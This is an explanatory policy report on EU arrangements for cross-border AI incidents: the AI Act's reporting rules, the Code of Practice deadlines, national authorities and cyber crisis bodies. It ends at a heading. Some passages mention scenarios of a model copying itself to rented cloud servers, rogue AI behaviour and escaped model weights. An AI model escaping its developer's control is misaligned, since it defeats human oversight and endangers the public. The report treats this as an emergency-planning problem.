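# How the European Union would coordinate its response to a cross-border AI incident

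## Who responds to a crisis in the European Union, and what an AI incident is

In the European Union, an AI incident that harms people in several countries at once falls under both the AI Act and the Union's crisis arrangements. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the Union's law on AI systems and models. It requires companies to report serious incidents to public authorities and gives those authorities powers over the product. Through the crisis arrangements, the 27 member states share information, coordinate government action and send each other aid during disasters such as floods, epidemics and cyberattacks.

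A single failure could call for both. Someone may have to order a company to withdraw a faulty model on the same day that hospitals in three countries run short of staff and power. Under the EU treaties, no single official in Europe can give both kinds of order.

### Who holds which powers

Member states manage their own emergencies. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 196 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers civil protection, meaning rescue, evacuation and relief after a disaster. It allows the Union to support member states' work and encourage them to cooperate, but not to harmonise their laws. Police forces, fire brigades and armies answer to national or regional governments.

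Cybersecurity follows the same division. The main text is the Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), or Cyber Blueprint, a non-binding recommendation. Member states have primary responsibility for responding to any cyber incident that affects them, and EU bodies cooperate with them because the effects may cross borders. Informing the public is also a national task, though governments and the European Commission aim to coordinate what they tell people "to the extent possible".

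The Union has more power of its own under the AI Act, which regulates companies. National authorities still enforce the rules for most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises and enforces those for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots, coding agents and many other products run. It can demand documents from the company that provides a model, require the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company, without going through a national government.

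The Commission could remove a model from the whole European market, but it could not give orders to fire brigades. If a country's hospitals are failing, its government can call out the army, but it has no direct power under the AI Act's model rules over the company whose model caused the problem. A good response therefore needs the Commission and the national government to talk to each other early.

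### The institutions

The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. In a crisis it gathers information, connects the EU bodies involved and manages the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), the 24-hour office through which countries request emergency aid.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Its staff supervise general-purpose AI models, so when the AI Act gives the Commission a power over a model's provider, the AI Office does the work.

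The Council of the European Union brings together ministers from the 27 governments. Its Presidency rotates among the member states every six months; Ireland holds it until the end of 2026, and Lithuania follows. The Presidency normally decides whether to activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements (IPCR), through which the Council coordinates governments in a major crisis. The country holding the Presidency therefore has considerable influence over how fast a crisis reaches the ministers.

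ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyses reports from national sources, organises exercises and provides the secretariat for two networks of national cyber authorities. It helps to handle an incident only on request. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) contrasts ENISA, which works at the supranational level, above the member states, with the Council, where ministers represent their own governments.

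"National authorities" covers several different offices in each country:

- A market surveillance authority checks products, including AI systems, and can restrict or withdraw them.
- A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, deals with the technical side of cyber incidents.
- A cyber crisis management authority coordinates the national response when such an incident grows large.
- Civil protection authorities look after rescue and relief.

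Ruohonen and colleagues expect cybersecurity set-ups to differ widely between the 27 countries, but this is a hypothesis, and they did not survey the countries. An official looking for a counterpart abroad may first have to find out which office to call.

### Three levels of response

European cyber planners divide a response into technical, operational and political levels. The Commission set out this scheme in 2017, and the Cyber Blueprint keeps it. Suppose malicious software locks hospital records in two member states.

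At the technical level, specialists in the national CSIRTs examine the software to find out what happened, use the CSIRTs Network to compare their findings, and look for a fix.

At the operational level, national cyber crisis authorities work out how the attack is affecting their countries and what to do about it. For example, they track how many hospitals have closed their emergency rooms and whether the attack is spreading to pharmacies. They share their findings through a network named EU-CyCLONe, which proposes ways to limit the damage and briefs politicians.

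At the political level, governments meet in the Council, where ministers deal with issues that officials cannot settle, such as a joint diplomatic response to the state behind an attack.

These levels do not form a chain of command. The CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe each decide for themselves when to activate, and ministers in the Council act by agreement among governments. Nobody has used the full system in a real crisis. In 2025, Ruohonen and colleagues knew of no truly large-scale, pan-European cyber crisis and concluded that it remained unclear how crisis management works at EU level.

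The EU has no comparable scheme for AI. The annexes to the Cyber Blueprint list crisis mechanisms for gas, aviation, food and space, among others, but none for AI. The AI Office is not listed among the bodies with a role, though the Commission, which it is part of, is.

### Incident, emergency and crisis

People who write about AI failures use "incident", "emergency" and "crisis" loosely. The clearest published distinction comes from Nguyen (2025), writing for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* as a scale of severity. An AI incident is limited in scope, does not spill over widely, and causes recoverable damage. An AI emergency moves faster and needs immediate national or even international intervention. An AI crisis, the most severe stage, is a disruption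 that causes large-scale harm and often spreads across borders or sectors.

The scale is useful for organising one's thoughts but much less useful to a duty officer, because it doesn't specify how many deaths, countries or hours turn an incident into an emergency. Gomez and colleagues found that no operational criteria exist anywhere for deciding when an AI incident should move beyond national handling to international coordination. They drew up eight criteria of their own and tested them on ten documented incidents. Five met the criteria for international escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of these incidents differently.

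One of the five had no starting moment. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 people a week were using ChatGPT while showing risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. ENISA calls this sort of problem a "creeping crisis", as distinct from an acute crisis, which strikes without warning. Arrangements triggered only by a single dramatic event will tend to miss creeping crises.

EU law adopts none of Nguyen's three terms. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as, roughly, an incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health or one of a few other grave results, but it does not define an AI emergency or an AI crisis. Cyber law has a category above the ordinary incident, the large-scale cybersecurity incident, which overwhelms a member state or significantly affects at least two. The Cyber Blueprint adds the "cyber crisis", in which such an incident has escalated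 until it disrupts the internal market or seriously endangers public safety in several member states. "AI emergency" is therefore only a working term for an AI incident that harms several member states at once and is too much for ordinary supervision to handle. No EU body is responsible for declaring one.

EU cyber law sets a high threshold for a crisis. In 2023 attackers used a flaw in a firewall product to compromise more than twenty Danish energy companies that had not installed an available update. The national cyber authority raised the threat level for the sector to "very high", but Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that the incident was not a cyber crisis under EU law.

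Other governments have begun to treat AI as a distinct source of emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that China's top authorities, including President Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session in April 2025, have called for the country to prepare for emergencies caused by AI.

### Three kinds of event

Definitions of "AI incident" also differ. The Future Society brought 36 experts from 12 countries together in London in December 2025 to discuss serious AI incidents. According to its report *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), existing definitions disagree on points including whether an incident must involve a malfunction or can also be deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. The distinction matters for the European arrangements because the cause of an event affects who hears of it first. It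 is therefore useful to distinguish three kinds of event.

**People use AI in attacks.** One of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined was an espionage campaign by a state-sponsored group with links to China. The group used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic, to speed up its attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent did what its users wanted and did not malfunction. A European energy company that found such intruders in its network would contact its national CSIRT or cyber authority, and the case could then reach EU-CyCLONe. The company might never learn that the attackers had used AI. In the real case, Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, and its point of contact in the EU under the AI Act is the AI Office.

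**An AI system in service malfunctions.** An AI system controlling a city's water pumps might misread its sensors and shut the pumps down. The AI Act would class this system as high-risk because running critical infrastructure is one of the uses the law lists as risky. Under Article 73, the system's provider would have to report the incident to the market surveillance authority. The law firm Freshfields stresses that this duty is distinct from the one in Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to inform the AI Office.

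The water company might also have to report to the cyber authorities, because EU cyber law defines an incident by its effect on data and services and does not require an attacker. Two companies could therefore have to report the same water outage to two different authorities, while a third authority organises water tankers.

**A model acts outside its developer's control.** In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. In Europe, the AI Office would most likely receive the first report, if the developer noticed the escape and reported it. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm having occurred, and an escaped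 model may not have harmed anyone yet. Californian law, by contrast, expressly covers a model that evades its developer's control.

Meta and the UK AI Security Institute are among the organisations that have reported possible rogue behaviour by AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have mistakenly left a testing environment connected to the public internet. Researchers at the American institute RAND had already treated such loss of control as a class of risk that needs emergency planning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

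Some evidence suggests that governments are least ready for this last kind. Mengesha and colleagues rated how well a state could use various capabilities in different AI scenarios. By their ratings, existing institutions could partly absorb the cyberattacks, but not the losses of control. The evidence is thin because the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and had mostly British institutions in mind. Still, it is consistent with the Cyber Blueprint's annexes, which include many mechanisms for cyber incidents and none for AI.

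One weakness of sorting events by cause is that responders often learn the cause late. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the first signs of an AI emergency would probably resemble an ordinary outage or security failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. AI was not involved, but an AI failure might have looked much the same in the first hour. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because people can rarely establish it at the start. They point to the international rules on disease outbreaks, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

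In practice, the channel will depend on who notices the incident first and what they think it is. A wrong guess delays the response, and so does doubt about who is in charge, as The Future Society warns. None of the bodies in the table below has authority over the whole response.

| Body | Level | Main task in an AI incident or a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | National, under the AI Act | Receive reports on high-risk AI systems; can restrict or withdraw a system |
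| National CSIRTs, joined in the CSIRTs Network | Technical | Find the cause of a cyber incident and share technical information |
| National cyber crisis authorities, joined in EU-CyCLONe | Operational | Assess the impact, propose ways to limit it and brief the political level |
| National civil protection authorities | National | Carry out rescue and relief; request or offer aid across borders |
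| ENISA | Technical and operational | Supports both cyber networks and analyses national reports |
| AI Office | Within the Commission, under the AI Act | Supervises general-purpose AI models and receives reports on serious incidents with the most capable ones |
| European Commission | Operational and political | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, connects EU crisis bodies and manages the ERCC |
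| Council of the European Union | Political | Coordinates the governments' response through the IPCR |
| Presidency of the Council | Political | Normally decides whether to activate the IPCR, and chairs its meetings |

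## Reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems to national authorities

When a high-risk AI system fails and causes serious harm, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the company behind it to report to a market surveillance authority. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but has had little practical effect, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. By the summer of 2026, several member states had not named an authority to receive the reports.

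### Who reports, and how fast

The provider must report an incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred, wherever the provider has its headquarters. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank, is the deployer.

Suppose ambulance services in four countries use one company's software to rank emergency calls by urgency, a purpose the AI Act lists as high-risk. A faulty update makes the software rank heart attacks as minor complaints. The company would have to report the incident to an authority in each country. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of that article of the Act, contains no rule for choosing a lead authority among the four.

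The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. However slowly the investigation goes, the provider must normally report within 15 days of when it or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. The limit is two days for two kinds of incident and ten days for deaths. The authority has seven days to act after receiving the report.

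| What happened | Provider's last day to report | Authority's last day to act, if the provider uses all its time |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | Day 2 | Day 9 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Day 2 | Day 9 |
| Death of a person | Day 10 | Day 17 |
| Any other serious incident | Day 15 | Day 22 |

These deadlines are long for an emergency. EU cyber law, by comparison, requires an early warning within 24 hours. Article 73 does require providers to report "immediately" and to take account of the incident's severity, and it lets them send an incomplete report first and complete it later. But the deadlines still leave a company room to wait for legal advice before it reports.

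The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, which by definition is one that an AI system led to. A provider that doesn't know whether its software caused a blackout can therefore argue that the period hasn't started. The article is stricter about deaths, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for comment in September 2025, would give a deployer 24 hours to inform the provider after identifying a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's duties, including reporting the incident. If the provider doesn't know where the incident happened, the report would go to the authority in the country where the deployer has its place of business.

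"Widespread infringement" is the only part of Article 73 designed for cross-border harm. The term covers breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests, such as public health, in at least two member states other than the one where the breach or the company originated. It also covers the same breach by the same operator in at least three member states at once. The emergency-call software might well qualify, which would cut the reporting deadline from ten days to two. But the company would have to accept that it had probably broken EU law before applying the shorter deadline, and few companies will want to do that in the first 48 hours.

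The Commission's draft requires a report of a widespread infringement only if the infringement is also a serious incident, meaning that one of the harms listed in the Act has already occurred. This removes most of the early warning that such reports could provide, since the definition of a widespread infringement includes breaches that are only "likely" to cause harm.

### The four harms

Article 3(49) lists four harms. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes at least one of them, directly or indirectly:

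- death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption to critical infrastructure, or to the way it is managed, that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had broadly criticised many of the terms in the definition of "serious incident" as undefined or vague. The European Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour.

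The draft also counts only harm that arises while people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It therefore covers malfunctions better than deliberate misuse. If criminals find an unexpected way to use a working system to harm people, the provider could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report under Article 73.

"Indirectly" is a broad term in the draft. The Commission counts harm as indirect if it would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident, even when a human decision came in between. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. The same is true if a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk and the doctor therefore misses an illness. This matters in an emergency because AI systems in hospitals or control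 rooms will often cause harm through the decisions of people who rely on them.

Serious harm to health includes life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital, and even temporary impairment of a bodily function. These thresholds are fairly low, so one patient spending an extra night in hospital because of a faulty system would count as serious harm.

The Commission narrows the definition for fundamental rights. The Act does not use the word "serious" for these infringements, so a literal reader might report every one. The Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action. The draft is not quite consistent about this, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a bank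 refusing a loan to a single person.

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission takes its criteria for environmental damage from other EU laws, including how far the damage extends and whether nature can recover. The draft is unfinished in several places, including the list of examples, which ends in an empty pair of brackets.

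### A power cut repaired in a day

Suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid misjudges demand and cuts off a city. Engineers restore the power the next day.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and an AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, narrowed this term. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition risked making more systems high-risk than was justified. Systems that serve only to optimise performance or improve efficiency no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The new definition would probably cover software that decides which districts lose power, but not software that forecasts electricity prices.

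The power cut would then easily count as serious, because the European Commission gives "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example, which a city without electricity would certainly experience.

But it would not count as irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption are far more drastic:

- damage that requires people to rebuild physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialised equipment not readily available
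- contamination of water, soil or air
- loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore
- permanent loss of a power substation, rail junction or similar site that would take years to replace
- loss of a satellite

Even a week-long blackout falls well outside this list if it leaves the equipment intact. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 would probably not have qualified either, even if AI had caused it, because airlines and hospitals got their computers working again. The category of harm in Article 3(49) that sounds most like an emergency therefore excludes most of the infrastructure emergencies that Europeans are likely to experience.

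Under the draft, a provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should still send an initial report. An authority could therefore hear about a long blackout on the second day, even if engineers later repair everything. A blackout that ends after one day would leave no such doubt by the deadline.

A short power cut could still be reportable because of its consequences. If someone who depends on a ventilator at home dies, the system has indirectly led to a death. If a hospital's stock of medicines spoils, that may be serious harm to property. These would be sensible grounds for a report, but another part of the draft appears to rule them out for the electricity sector.

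### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Article 73(9) of the AI Act is meant to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. It applies to providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for infrastructure, recruitment and credit scoring. If such a provider is already subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

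The European Commission applies this exception to whole sectors. Operators of water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure have to report disruptions under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers essential services. The Commission therefore concludes that Article 73 requires reports about AI in these sectors only when fundamental rights are at stake. It also applies the exception to financial firms that report under their own digital resilience law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the draft the same way and welcomes the clarity it gives businesses that feared duplicate reports.

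One of the Commission's examples of a reportable incident is an AI system that systematically cuts power to low-income areas. But if a system cut power to rich and poor areas alike and people died, the provider would not have to report it under Article 73. The provider of the water-pump controller described earlier would not have to report its failure either, unless the failure infringed fundamental rights.

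This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. Article 73(3) sets a special two-day limit for disruptions of critical infrastructure. If the systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt, the limit applies only to other kinds of system that happen to disrupt it. The draft also contradicts itself, because it earlier treats a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too, provided that an AI system caused the disruption and that it is irreversible.

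The wording of Article 73(9) also suggests a narrower exception, because it depends on whether the *provider* is subject to equivalent rules. When a water supply or power grid fails, the operator usually reports it, and in AI Act terms the operator is a deployer. A software company that sells the operator a control system may have no such duty. On this reading, the software company would still have to report to the market surveillance authority, and the exception would mainly cover operators that build their own AI and suppliers that fall under NIS2 themselves.

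The Commission's approach does not necessarily cause delay, since the operator must alert its own authority within 24 hours under either directive. But the AI authorities could miss information about the cause, because the operator's first report goes to a different office and describes a service that has stopped, and it may not mention AI. The Commission has promised to explain later how the various reporting laws interact.

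Article 73(10) makes a separate exception for medical devices. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, its provider reports only infringements of fundamental rights under this article, to an authority that the member state chooses. The provider reports deaths and injuries through the reporting system for medical devices. If diagnostic software killed patients in three countries, the market surveillance authorities for AI might therefore learn of it from health authorities or news reports rather than from the provider.

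Cars, aircraft, ships and some other products fall entirely outside Article 73 because they have their own safety laws. The Omnibus added machinery to this group, but Article 73 still covers lifts and toys. The Commission's draft still gives machinery as an example of a product whose incidents companies must report, so it is out of date on this point.

### From the national authority to the Commission

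While reporting the incident, the provider must also investigate it without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates and changes to log files among such alterations. A company that wants to patch emergency-call software must therefore tell the authority first, but it does not have to wait for permission.

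Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority must take "appropriate measures" under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. These measures can go as far as withdrawing the system.

If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Since the Omnibus, these bodies obtain documents about an AI system through that authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

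The most important step for a cross-border emergency is in Article 73(11), which requires national authorities to tell the Commission about any serious incident immediately, even if they have not yet acted on it. After the failure of the emergency-call software, each of the four national authorities might see only a few misjudged calls at first. The Commission would receive all four notifications and could see that the incidents had a common cause. Because the paragraph covers "any" serious incident, not only those that a provider has reported, an authority that learns of one from the press arguably has to notify the Commission too.

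Neither the Act nor the draft specifies how many hours "immediately" allows a national authority, although the draft sets a limit of 24 hours for deployers. The draft's section on what the Commission should do next is a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an alert system. However, Article 73(11) refers to an existing procedure for dangerous products, through which member states and the Commission exchange rapid alerts.

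The Omnibus, whose full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authorities. For systems built on a company's own model, there are exceptions for critical infrastructure, products such as medical devices, and some uses by police, courts and banks. The duty to report incidents with the models themselves is separate.

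This route gets the report to the Commission sooner, but the report may not reach the country where the incident happened, which needs it most. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. Suppose an American company with a representative in Dublin built the emergency-call software on its own model, and the software failed in Portugal. The new paragraph would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one, though it would be free to inform both.

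### Whether the duty has begun

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

The postponement did not cover Article 73. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the new dates apply only to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Providers have therefore arguably had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026.

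The argument is weak because Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, is in the postponed part. Until it applies, no system is legally high-risk, so providers have nothing to report on. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also postponed, so even on the stricter view half of the reporting chain would be missing. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties that start in late 2027. A company could still report voluntarily, but an authority would struggle to penalise one that did not.

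For systems already on the market by December 2027, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private grid operator that installs an AI system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could run it for a decade without Article 73 applying. Infrastructure companies keep their equipment for a long time, so the exemption could leave out many of the systems that matter most in an emergency.

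The guidance is late too. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September and the consultation ran until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still listed it as unpublished around July 2026, and no final version appears to have come out since. The postponement gives the Commission time to resolve the contradiction over critical infrastructure before anyone has to rely on the text.

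### How ready the national authorities are

Under the Act, member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. Most missed the deadline. According to a count by the Future of Life Institute, by 17 June 2026 nine of the 27 had designated both, twelve had made some progress, such as putting a bill before parliament, and six had designated neither.

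Each country must also have a single point of contact, which other governments and the Commission can contact. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight on the Commission's list. The list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of these (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final national adoption and had no entry for France, Germany or Poland. The Commission can take a member state to court over such delays after a formal infringement procedure.

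The law firm CMS gives a much higher figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which maintains that the member states did notify their authorities as required. Both counts could be true, since they may measure different things. Every country already has many bodies that check particular products, and CMS describes a "vast number" of authorities in each member state, while the lower figures track formal designation under the AI Act. Under either count, a provider could struggle to find the right office within two days.

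Ireland, for example, has named 15 authorities, including the central bank and the data protection and health and safety regulators, according to CADE's *EU AI Act enforcement gears up with 15 authorities named in Ireland*. A new National AI Office is to coordinate them. The provider of a faulty system might have to work out which of the 15 is responsible, or send the report to the coordinator and rely on it to act quickly.

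Member states must report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff, but there seems to be no public figure for staff across the EU. An authority that has been designated but not staffed can do little with an incident report in seven days, so the number of designations probably overstates how many countries could handle one.

The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national governance as one reason compliance became harder than expected. On 6 August 2026, days after the AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) described member states as still building their enforcement structures. On 18 November, national officials compared their experience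 of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). National authorities have about a year before the first mandatory reports on high-risk systems could arrive.

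## Reporting incidents with general-purpose AI models to the AI Office

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires them to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. They must do this "without undue delay", and must also inform national authorities "as appropriate".

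The reporting duty covers only models with systemic risk, those so advanced that their failures or misuse could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect it.

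Article 55 is much vaguer than Article 73. It does not specify a deadline in days, what a report must contain, or which national authority should be told about an incident and when. The European Commission left Article 55(1)(c) out of its draft guidance on serious incidents. Most of the detail comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### Deadlines under the Code of Practice

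Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers can sign it and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reporting rules in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter. The deadlines mostly match those for high-risk systems.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report to the AI Office under the Code | Report to a national authority under Article 73 |
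|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Widespread infringement in several member states | No separate deadline | 2 days |

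A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy of the model, so the five-day deadline covers one of the events governments would most want to know about. But five days is a long time to wait if a copy is already running on someone else's computers.

The Code has no equivalent of the "widespread infringement" category in Article 73. A provider has the same 15 days to report that its model has injured people, whether the injuries occurred in one member state or twelve.

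In other ways the Code is slightly stricter than Article 73. The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report in every category. Under Article 73, a suspicion triggers the duty only for deaths; for other harms, the provider must have established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused them. The Code's deadlines do not apply in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. A large emergency might qualify, and a company busy containing it could plausibly argue that it had no time to report.

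A model's provider may also be slow to find out about an incident. If a hospital's triage software runs on a general-purpose model and begins to fail, the hospital and the software company will notice first. Samwald and colleagues therefore have signatories look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and software companies how to report problems.

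After the initial report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. There is no deadline for resolving an incident, so the final report has no fixed due date.

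### What a report contains

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the nine items in the Code. The initial report must cover seven of them, as far as the provider knows the answers:

- when the incident started and ended
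- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows how the model was involved
- what the provider has done or intends to do
- what the provider recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also adds any related patterns the provider has found while monitoring the model, which can include data on near misses.

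The nine items do not include which member states the incident has affected. The AI Office could work this out from the description of the victims, or ask. But an official deciding which governments to call would need that information in the first hour, and a tenth item covering it would be easy to add.

The template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, a smaller omission that the law firm network act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

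The provider's recommendations could be the most useful part of the report in an emergency, because the provider will usually understand its model better than any authority. It might, for example, advise hospitals to switch off a feature. The Act lets the Commission decide whether to intervene after such a report, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, whereas national authorities must take measures after a report on a high-risk system.

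The provider also investigates its own incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent external investigation. The AI Office can ask further questions, but its first account of what went wrong comes from the company that stands to lose the most from the findings. To make companies more willing to report, the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

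### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the reporting commitment. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

The number of signatories, 21, is a poor measure of coverage, because the chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Several signatories are small firms that may never have such a model. The absence of Meta and the Chinese developers matters more, particularly where they publish their models' weights, because many companies can then run copies that the developer cannot monitor.

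Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55 and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate their compliance "through other means". They therefore have to report serious incidents, but their only binding deadline is "without undue delay". The Commission would probably use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark. A company that took three weeks to report a death would struggle to defend the delay, though one that took eight days to report stolen model weights would have a better case.

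Signing the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act either, since, according to the Code, even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Whether the duty covers models or only systems

Article 55 concerns models, but the definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper quotes, covers only a failure "of an AI system" that leads to one of the four harms described earlier. A system is the working product built around a trained model. Read literally, the definition means that a provider has to report only when a system has failed.

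The wording has limited effect because a model does nothing until someone connects it to software that gives it inputs and uses its outputs, and by then there is arguably a system. An AI agent, for example, is a model with tools and a program that lets it use them repeatedly. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports a broad reading. It says the duty to report arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (DATUREX, *Recital 115*). Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

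The literal reading would matter most if someone stole a model's weights. A thief who copies a file from a server has not made any AI system malfunction, and may not have harmed anyone yet. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a theft, but the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A company could therefore argue that the theft is not a serious incident and that the deadline never applied.

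One can reasonably reply that Samwald and colleagues expressly mention the exfiltration of weights, and that the Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the deadline would still have a use on the lawyers' reading, because it would shorten the reporting period from 15 days to five for breaches that also cause, for instance, serious harm to property. The Code's wording therefore does not prove that its drafters meant to cover thefts that have not yet harmed anyone, though signatories would be wise to report such thefts anyway.

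### Models still in testing

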